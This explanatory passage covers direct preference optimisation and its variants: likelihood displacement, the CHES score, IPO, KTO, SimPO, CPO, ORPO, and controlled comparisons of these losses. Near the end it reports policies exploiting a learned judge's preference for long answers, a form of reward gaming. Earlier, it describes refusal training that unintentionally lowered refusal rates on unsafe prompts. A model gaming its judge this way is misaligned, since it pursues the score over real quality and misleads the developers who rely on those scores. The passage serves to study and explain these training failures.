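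The DPO loss can improve while the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Earlier papers had reported it repeatedly. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a clear example from GPT-2 Medium, trained on 100 pairs of dialogue answers. Over 1,000 passes through the data, the average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for the preferred answers and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones. That is far more passes than normal, but the average for the preferred answers had already fallen to −281 after 100.

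Once an answer's probability starts to fall during DPO training, it tends to keep falling. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes with a beta of 0.01. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became less likely again in each of the next three.

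If the two answers in a pair lose probability, other answers must gain the same amount in total. The amount is tiny, since an answer with a log-probability of −40 has a probability of about 4 in a billion billion. But all answers depend on the same weights, so a fall in the probability of one refusal may be part of a fall in the probability of refusals generally.

### When the preferred answer falls

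Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and $w$ for the weight. After one small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx \eta\beta w \left( \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l \right) \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx \eta\beta w \left( g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2 \right)$$

The gap grows by $\eta\beta w\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The preferred answer's probability still falls whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. This product is large when the two answers' probabilities depend on the weights in similar ways, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the preferred one.

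Preference datasets contain many such pairs. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) quote one from the widely used UltraFeedback dataset in which both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and only one adds that Dan is the protagonist. They found that $g_w \cdot g_l$ was positive in 71.4% of the held-out UltraFeedback pairs they tested.

An answer's probability also depends on the other pairs in the dataset. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one. With many pairs, these effects can conflict, and a preferred answer may become less likely because it resembles a rejected answer in another pair.

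### One prompt and one-word answers

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, answers with many tokens, interference between examples or the preceding supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment that removed most of these possible causes. They asked each model whether it agreed with a statement, which it answered with a single token. After one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts.

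| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability, before and at its lowest | Similar tokens that gained | Different or opposite tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | yes | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No, with a leading space | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | yes | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no | yes, Yeah |
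| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, other spellings of the preferred word gained probability, which is harmless. When the two tokens had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning also gained, so training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it say "Yes". Skipping the supervised fine-tuning gave similar results.

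Razin and colleagues explain this by how a model computes probabilities. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own list of numbers, called its unembedding. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities.

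A language model computes every token's score from the same hidden embedding, so a DPO step that prefers "No" to "Never" also changes the scores of other tokens. The step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never", which raises the score of every token whose unembedding points that way. If training could adjust each score separately, the step would change only the scores of "No" and "Never", and "No" would always become more probable. In an invented example, each unembedding has two numbers: the first runs from negative to affirmative, and the second measures emphasis. The unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is (1, −1), and the step moves the hidden embedding by half of that.

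| Token | Unembedding | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.850 | 0.745 |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 1) | −1.5 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.5 | 0.100 | 0.238 |

"Never" is a more extreme "No", so moving away from "Never" means moving towards "Yes". The step succeeds by DPO's measure, because "No" goes from 17 times as likely as "Never" to 46 times as likely. In a real model the unembeddings change too, and that part of the update favours the preferred token. Which effect is larger depends on the geometry of the vectors.

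Answers with many tokens add a further cause. After the point where two answers diverge, the rejected answer's tokens follow text that does not occur in the preferred answer, so no upward push balances the downward push at those positions. Suppose that three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and a gradient step on the scores pushes down only the third. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The first token gains all the probability that the third lost and some of the second's.

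Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), it lowers the probability of every response except the one in which the model was already most confident. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) observed the effect in Pythia-410M, a small model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, and found that the probability of already unlikely answers fell especially steeply.

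### A score for troublesome pairs

For longer answers, the analysis by Razin and colleagues depends on the hidden embeddings at every position. They condense it into the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected answer, then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

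The score has the same form as the condition under which the preferred answer's probability falls, but with sums of hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts more displacement. The score is specific to a model, and computing it requires one forward pass over the dataset and access to the model's hidden embeddings.

To test whether the CHES score predicts displacement, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. Displacement became more severe with each step up in score, and in the lowest-scoring group the preferred answers became more likely. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of the hidden embeddings at the final position, both simpler measures, predicted displacement. The results held for two other models and a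 second dataset.

In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer is often longer than the preferred one. Nearly all products between hidden embeddings are positive in current models, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. Razin and colleagues therefore divide by length when they use the score to choose data.

### Refusal training that produced fewer refusals

Displacement caused the clearest damage in an experiment on safety training by Razin and colleagues. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. When only one answer was a refusal, a judge model marked it as preferred. When both answers were of the same type, a reward model picked the better one.

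On the training prompts, DPO training meant only to make the models refuse lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. Because the training had no other aim, a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result.

Both models already refused most of these prompts, and in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another resembles training it to prefer "No" over "Never", and probability moved from refusals to compliance. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset.

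Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less than filtering did. DPO caused no displacement on a different dataset, where the answers came from a variety of models and people labelled them.

Filtering had to remove at least 85% of the pairs. Keeping any share up to 15% worked equally well, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that discarded pairs may still contain useful information. Their method makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and combines the results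 into an update. They report improvements over existing methods on several model families, including Qwen3 and Gemma-3.

### Harmless and harmful displacement

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They infer that displacement is often benign when models are trained to follow general instructions, because DPO has made many models better at this.

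Some displacement is unavoidable on average if the preferred answers are distributed exactly like the reference model's own answers. Fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers first makes them typical of what it writes. Over the reference model's own answers, the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) is minus a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* cites earlier work that concludes from this that DPO inevitably makes preferred answers less likely. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the best policy lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's answers by 0.33. The argument depends on the exact match and does not apply to every pair.

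A fall in the log-probability of preferred answers is therefore not enough to show that training has made the model worse. In the experiment by Pipano and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8% of comparisons after one pass, although many preferred summaries had become less likely. The figure fell to 45.0% after two passes and 34.7% after four. To tell harmless displacement from harmful, a developer has to sample answers from the trained model and read or score them.

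### Changing the balance of the update

The simplest remedy is to push the rejected answer down less hard. The *DPO-Shift* loss multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor f, usually a little below 1:

$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - f\,\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Yang and colleagues show that, compared with a DPO step, this raises the preferred answer's log-probability by an amount proportional to (1 − f) times $g_w \cdot g_l$. The remedy therefore works best on pairs of similar answers, where displacement is worst. But it also reduces the margin, and the model ranks fewer held-out pairs correctly as f decreases.

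With f at 0.95, Llama 3-8B had a perplexity of 4.5 on held-out preferred answers, compared with 19.0 after DPO, so it gave their tokens a typical probability of 22% rather than 5%. But it scored slightly lower than the DPO model on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scored answers out of 10, with 6.44 against 6.51. The best fixed value of f for Llama was 0.9, which scored 6.74, but the same value scored below DPO for Qwen 2-7B. With f at 0.5, both models did clearly worse than with DPO. With f at 1.05, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

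Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024. It subtracts a penalty from the gap whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In the example with log-probabilities of −42 and −51, the preferred answer's log-probability has fallen by 2. If the penalty is five times that fall, the gap drops from 8 to −2 and the DPO loss becomes 0.80, higher than at the start, so training no longer rewards widening the gap in this way. The penalty's strength is another setting to tune. *LookAlike* (2025), which trains models to write plausible wrong options for mathematics questions, reports that DPO-Positive helps only when the two answers differ by many edits.

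Another remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning term with a weight of λ, as SLiC-HF does. This term pushes up the preferred answer's probability throughout training. *LookAlike* warns that the term's gradient can conflict with DPO's, so it alternates between the two kinds of training. Yuan, Yu and colleagues tested the combined loss on Llama-3-8B with five values of λ between 0.01 and 0.5. The best value, 0.03, raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 24.3% to 26.1% and left the unadjusted rate at 21.9%.

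The term protects the preferred answers in the dataset, but not necessarily anything else. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about company filings, using log-probabilities averaged per token and a λ of 0.5. Across eight runs, the preferred answers ended about as likely as they began. At least 96% of the growth in the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely. Their probability per token fell by a factor of about a million in the compressed 4-bit model used for training. On the uncompressed model, the margin was less than half as large.

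Yuan then measured accuracy on three tasks with strict output formats.

| Task | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the company, section and date of a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Writing a request to a software tool | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Sorting questions under five fixed labels | 93.8% | 63.6% |

On the sorting task, the model chose more wrong labels and invented labels not on the list. Most of the preference pairs favoured long, detailed prose, whereas the sorting task called for only a label. Yuan did no runs without the supervised term, so the experiment cannot show which part of the update caused the damage. A lack of relevant training pairs cannot be the whole explanation, because the extraction task had none either and performance on it barely fell.

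## Other training losses that need no reward model

Researchers have published dozens of variants of DPO since 2023. Like DPO, most run existing answers through the policy, score each from its log-probability, and take gradient steps on a loss. They differ from DPO in the function applied to the gap between two answers' scores, the kind of label, the reference model, or the supervised fine-tuning that normally comes first.

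### A fixed target for the gap

The log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) is $h_w$ for the preferred answer and $h_l$ for the rejected one. The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap $h_w - h_l$ grows. Only labels favouring the other answer stop this growth, so the gap has no limit when the labels are unanimous. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 100% only if the difference in reward is infinite, which outweighs any KL penalty. The best policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever beta is. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so every pair in them appears unanimous.

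RLHF has the same flaw in theory. In practice the reward model reduces it, because a network fitted to finite data outputs finite rewards. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that DPO lacks this restraint because it has no reward model.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to fix this. In place of a reward, IPO maximises the probability that a judge prefers the policy's answer to an answer from some fixed policy μ:

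$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. The objective also doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula, so it can handle circular preferences, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out.

The best policy has the same form as in RLHF, with the probability of winning in place of the reward. Suppose that there are only two answers, that every judge prefers the same one, and that μ gives each answer half the time. The preferred answer wins 75% of its comparisons: all of those against the other answer and half of those against itself. The rejected answer wins 25%. The log-ratios of the best policy therefore differ by 0.5/β, and IPO trains towards that gap with a squared loss:

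$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left( h_w - h_l - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2$$

At a beta of 0.1 the target gap is 5, so training should multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 150. If only 88% of labels favour that answer, the loss is lowest at a gap of 3.8. DPO with the same beta and labels would settle at a gap of 20, so a beta that suits one method is a poor guide to the other. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic test by Azar and colleagues in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

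The squared loss still controls only the gap between the two answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the loss does not keep each answer's probability near its starting value, so both answers in a pair can become less likely, as with DPO. The target gap is also measured relative to the reference model, so a pair can reach it while the rejected answer is still more likely than the chosen one, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves.

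IPO also sets the same target whether two answers differ trivially or one is right and the other wrong. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, argue that not knowing how much better the preferred answer is causes a problem for all such methods. If both answers are good, a model should probably imitate both, but a preference alone doesn't show that both are good. Their Ratings DPO subtracts a multiple of the difference in ratings from the DPO margin, so training separates two answers further when their ratings are far apart. On average over three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it had a higher win rate than DPO, IPO and SimPO (discussed below). But the method needs ratings, which in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, so it again relies on an outside scorer.

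### Allowing for wrong labels

Two simple changes to DPO assume that a share ε of the labels is the wrong way round. With m for the margin β(h_w − h_l), they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{conservative}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Conservative DPO treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε. With ε at 0.1, the loss on a pair is lowest when the implied probability of the preference is 90%, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2, so the target is finite, as in IPO. The drawback is that the method adds uncertainty to labels that already contain some. If everyone really prefers one answer but 10% of the labels are wrong, that answer is preferred in 90% of the labels, and conservative DPO fits 82%.

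Robust DPO subtracts the loss for the reversed label instead. Averaged over many labels, the errors cancel, and the expected loss equals the DPO loss on clean data. However, DPO gives each pair a weight that fades to zero as the margin grows, and robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to that weight, or 0.125 when ε is 0.1. The weight therefore never fades to zero, which is risky because the loss can always be reduced by making rejected answers less likely.

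Both methods need an estimate of ε. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which would put ε at about 0.16 if every disagreement were one person's mistake. Some disagreements are differences of taste, so the true figure is probably lower.

### Single answers marked good or bad

Pairs of answers are awkward to collect from people using a product, who see one answer and may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on such labels. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) traces KTO's loss to prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

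With one answer per prompt, there is no second implicit reward to subtract, so KTO needs something else to compare with. It uses a number z, equal to beta times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average implicit reward of the policy's own answers. The losses for a good and a bad answer are

$$\lambda_w\big(1 - \sigma(\hat r - z)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_l\big(1 - \sigma(z - \hat r)\big)$$

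Training raises the implicit reward of good answers above z and lowers that of bad ones below it. The two weights let a developer correct for a dataset with many more labels of one kind, or make errors on bad answers count for more. *SynPO* (2025) counts three settings to tune, the two weights and beta, compared with one for DPO.

KTO also differs from DPO on difficult examples. Its push is strongest when the implicit reward equals z and weakens as the reward moves away from z in either direction. A good answer with an implicit reward 4 below z gets a push of 0.018 (for a weight of 1), whereas a pair with a margin of −4 gets a push of 0.98 from DPO. KTO therefore nearly ignores the examples that the model gets most wrong. This helps if those examples are mislabelled, but if they are hard cases that the developer cares about, the model learns little from them.

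### Length bias and SimPO

Models trained on preferences tend to write longer answers than the quality justifies, a problem known as length bias. One cause is the labels, since human and model judges often favour longer answers. Another is the DPO loss, which adds up log-probabilities over tokens and gives each token equal weight, so an answer with more tokens has more influence on the update.

R-DPO addresses this by adding $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the DPO margin, where |y| is the number of tokens. If the preferred answer is longer, its extra length counts towards the margin, so training does less to raise its probability. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists R-DPO among the variants meant to control verbosity.

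Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed more. They started from a mismatch between training and use. DPO scores an answer relative to the reference model, but a finished model generates text without one. After DPO training, only about half of the training pairs had a preferred answer with the higher average log-probability per token. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses that average as the score and drops the reference model:

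$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

The constant γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's. Raising γ improved the ranking of held-out pairs throughout the range tested, but the quality of the answers the model generated first rose and then fell.

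Dividing by length contributes more to SimPO's performance than the margin does. In a setup with Mistral-7B, SimPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Without the margin the figure was 16.8%, and without the division it was 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, as the model began to write long, repetitive text. Meng and colleagues also found that the rank correlation between average log-probability and length on held-out answers was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. Even so, the SimPO models' AlpacaEval answers were slightly shorter than the DPO model's in one setup and up to 26% longer in others.

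Dropping the reference model made SimPO's running time about 20% shorter and its peak memory about 10% lower than those of an ordinary DPO implementation. DPO can save the same memory by storing the reference log-probabilities before training. Without a reference model, SimPO's loss does not tie the policy to its starting point. Meng and colleagues used small learning rates and varied data to prevent drift, and they measured little. They warn, however, that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

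### One pair under three losses

Suppose that training is under way and a pair looks like this.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 20 | 50 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −30 | −40 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −28 | −50 |
| Log-ratio | 2 | −10 |
| Policy's average log-probability per token | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The gap between the log-ratios is 12. With typical settings, the three losses lead to three different updates.

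| Loss | Settings | Calculation | Loss on the pair | Next gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.1 | −log σ(0.1 × 12) | 0.26 | Widens the gap, with a weight of 0.23 |
| IPO | β = 0.1 | (12 − 5)² | 49 | Narrows the gap |
| SimPO | β = 2, γ = 1 | −log σ(−2.8 + 2.0 − 1) | 1.95 | Raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, with a weight of 0.86 |

The pair is mostly learned under DPO. Under IPO, training has already pushed the two answers too far apart, so the next step makes the preferred answer less likely relative to the rejected one. SimPO doesn't measure the change since training began. It compares how probable each answer's tokens are on average, and this average is higher for the rejected answer. SimPO therefore still ranks the pair wrongly, even though the preferred answer as a whole is far more likely.

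DPO pushes every token of both answers with the same strength, 0.023, which is its beta times its weight. SimPO divides by length, so it pushes each token of the short answer with a strength of 0.086 and each token of the long one with a strength of 0.034.

### Folding preferences into supervised fine-tuning

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which became known through work on machine translation, drops the reference model without dividing by length, and adds a supervised fine-tuning term:

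$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

CPO's supervised term keeps the preferred answer's probability from falling, as in SLiC-HF. Length bias remains a problem, and Meng and colleagues found that CPO models wrote answers about 50% longer than SimPO models.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) goes further and starts from a model that has had no supervised fine-tuning at all. Let p be the typical probability of a token in an answer, the exponential of its average log-probability. ORPO compares the odds, p/(1 − p):

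$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda\log\sigma\left( \log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l} \right)$$

If p is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67. Applying the logistic function to the log of their ratio gives 0.6, and the negative log of that is the preference term, 0.51 before weighting. A single training run teaches the model both to answer and to favour the preferred answers, with only one model in memory.

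ORPO's single stage is a weakness. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. ORPO in its original form reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 14.8%. When they did the supervised fine-tuning first and then trained on the preference term alone, it reached 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. The extra stage can be short. In another experiment, fine-tuning on about a tenth of UltraChat, a dataset of about 208,000 conversations, was enough for every method tested to reach at least 95% of its score with the full dataset.

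A supervised term in the loss may help a model keep its other skills. Meng and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 68.7% before preference training. After training, the four methods with a supervised term (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) scored between 64.6% and 67.4%, and the five without one scored between 43.9% and 58.2%. But those four also improved least on AlpacaEval, so they may just have changed the model less. The pattern did not appear with Mistral-7B-Instruct, which lost at most about 5 points under any method.

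### The methods side by side

| Method | Training data | Reference model | Main added setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | None beyond beta |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | None; beta fixes the target gap |
| Ratings DPO | Pairs with ratings | Yes | Trust in the ratings |
| Conservative and robust DPO | Pairs | Yes | Assumed share of wrong labels, ε |
| KTO | Single answers, good or bad | Yes | Weights for good and bad answers |
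| R-DPO | Pairs | Yes | Length penalty, α |
| SimPO | Pairs | No | Margin, γ |
| CPO | Pairs | No | Weight of the supervised term, λ |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | Weight of the preference term, λ |

Each setting added to a loss takes more trial runs to tune, and developers may not have the computing time for them. *SimPER* (2025) proposes a loss with no settings.

### Controlled comparisons

Papers that propose a method usually report that it beats DPO. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, a test with 500 technical prompts. They tuned the other methods too, but IPO, KTO, CPO and ORPO all had lower length-adjusted win rates than DPO in all four setups, and R-DPO narrowly beat DPO in three. SimPO had an advantage in tuning because the search covered 12 combinations of beta and γ for each learning rate, compared with three values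 of beta for DPO.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports a larger comparison, run with one shared program so that only the loss differed. Li trained the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 Instruct on pairs that the model had generated from GSM8K's training problems. Li tested 20 losses, including plain DPO, running each five times with different random seeds. With 19 comparisons against DPO, one or two could easily look significant by chance, so Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons.

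| Loss | Average accuracy on GSM8K | Difference from DPO, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 |
| CPO | 51.4% | +1.7 |
| Robust DPO | 50.9% | +1.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 50.7% | +1.0 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 |
| DPO | 49.8% | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 |

None of the 19 variants was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. (Li describes the robust version tested here as distributionally robust, so it may not be the formula given above.) The experiment makes large gains from a new loss unlikely, but it doesn't rule out gains of a few points. DPO's own results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and with five runs each, even ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not significant in the corrected test. A software fault also gave runs with different seeds the same data order, and for 12 of the losses all five runs ended at exactly the same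 training loss.

SimPO's poor result may be largely due to its settings. Li used published defaults for the variants, but ran SimPO with a beta of 0.1, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. With Li's γ of 0.5, the weight on a pair drops to one half only when the preferred answer's tokens are typically about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's. Hardly any pair reaches that ratio, so the weight barely falls during training.

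But SimPO came first with the same settings when Li moved to a model with 7 billion weights. For these runs Li used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network and leaves the original weights fixed. GSM8K accuracy depends on whether the scoring is strict, accepting only the expected answer format, or flexible, looking for a number in any format.

| Training at 7 billion weights | Strict scoring | Flexible scoring |
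|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 76.4% | 80.3% |

Li reports the strict scores as the main result, where SimPO leads DPO by only 26 problems out of 1,319. On the flexible scores, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth, so SimPO's win seems to reflect how the model trained with it writes down answers more than how well it does mathematics.

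Li attributes the reversal to scale. At 3 billion weights, SimPO scored 6.9% with both LoRA and full training, which suggests that LoRA alone does not explain the reversal, but Li did not run full training at 7 billion. The study covers one model family and mostly school mathematics. On a harder mathematics test, five methods, including one that used reinforcement learning, scored within 0.54 points of each other at 1.5 billion weights.

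Gorbatovski and colleagues filled some of these gaps. They compared eight losses, using Llama and Mistral models for general instructions and Qwen 2.5 models for mathematics. In the Llama tests, they tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each loss. On summaries of Reddit posts, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO won between 90.2% and 91.6% of comparisons. On Arena-Hard, with Llama 3.1 8B, their scores ranged from 19.0% for DPO to 21.5% for SimPO, with margins of error of about 2 points. Careful tuning therefore removed the large deficit that Li had found for SimPO, along with most of the advantage that Meng and colleagues had claimed for it.

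Basing the loss on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers did matter. The other four losses also train on pairs, but they push the preferred answer up and the rejected one down separately, and they scored between 13.5% and 17.3% on the same test. All four losses based on the gap beat all four of the others, which would happen by chance once in 70 times. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that the separate pushes waste training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The difference was not clear on easy tasks or with a smaller model. KTO was not in the comparison, but it too scores answers one at a time, so a developer who has pairs has some reason to avoid it. A developer who has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels cannot use the losses based on the gap, because they need pairs.

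Tuning had effects as large as these. The original versions of ORPO and ASFT, a related loss that uses separate terms to raise the preferred answer's probability and lower the rejected one's, have no beta. Adding and tuning one raised ORPO's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. Beating an untuned DPO by a similar amount therefore doesn't show that a new loss is better.

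## Training on fixed answers and on the model's own new answers

Most of the experiments so far used answers written before training began. As training changes the policy, a fixed dataset covers less and less of what the policy writes. A developer can address this by sampling new answers from the policy during training, but nobody has labelled those answers yet.

### One loop with one setting

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe offline and online DPO as the same loop:

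1. A generator, which is a copy of the policy, writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A judge scores the answers, and a program picks a preferred and a rejected one.
3. A gradient step on the DPO loss changes the policy's weights.
4. After every s steps, the program copies the policy's current weights to the generator.

| Form of DPO | When the generator gets new weights |
|---|---|
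| Offline | Never (s is infinite) |
| Iterative | After a full pass through the dataset |
| Semi-online | Every few steps; 5, 10 or 100 in these experiments |
| Online | After every step (s is 1) |

Offline training can also use answers from other models or from people, because the DPO loss works the same way wherever the answers came from.

Training on the model's new answers can correct side effects of the training itself. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO moved probability from refusals to compliant answers, most of which were not in the dataset. Offline training has no way to lower the probability of such answers. In online training, they would soon be sampled, and a judge could mark them as rejected. In mathematics runs with online and semi-online DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial fall in the log-probabilities of preferred answers, and adding a supervised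 fine-tuning term did not help.

The reference model can stay fixed or be updated together with the generator. If it is updated, the loss measures drift from a recent copy of the policy, so the policy can move further from its starting point over a long run. With a fixed reference and faster training, however, the mathematics models were more likely to collapse into very short answers, and their accuracy fell.

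### New answers need new labels

People can label answers between rounds of iterative DPO, but hardly between gradient steps. One of the online runs by Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes through the prompts. At one comparison per prompt per pass, people would have to make about 47,000 comparisons, and finish those for each step before training could continue. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts for the whole InstructGPT project.

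An automatic judge is therefore almost unavoidable. For chat prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues used Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model with 8 billion weights, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. For mathematics they used Math-Verify, a program that compares the final answer with a known solution and treats 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. They paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one and skipped any prompt whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. A general language model with suitable instructions can also be the judge.

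Only offline DPO works without a reward model or another judge during training. It still often relies on a judge indirectly, because a model such as GPT-4 labelled many of the public datasets.

With a learned judge, the policy can again exploit the judge's mistakes. Athene-RM-8B favours long answers, and the policies trained on its scores wrote longer and longer ones. To counter this, Lanchantin and colleagues adjusted the scores for length when choosing which version of a model to keep. Training only on chat prompts also lowered accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 47.4% to 35.0%.

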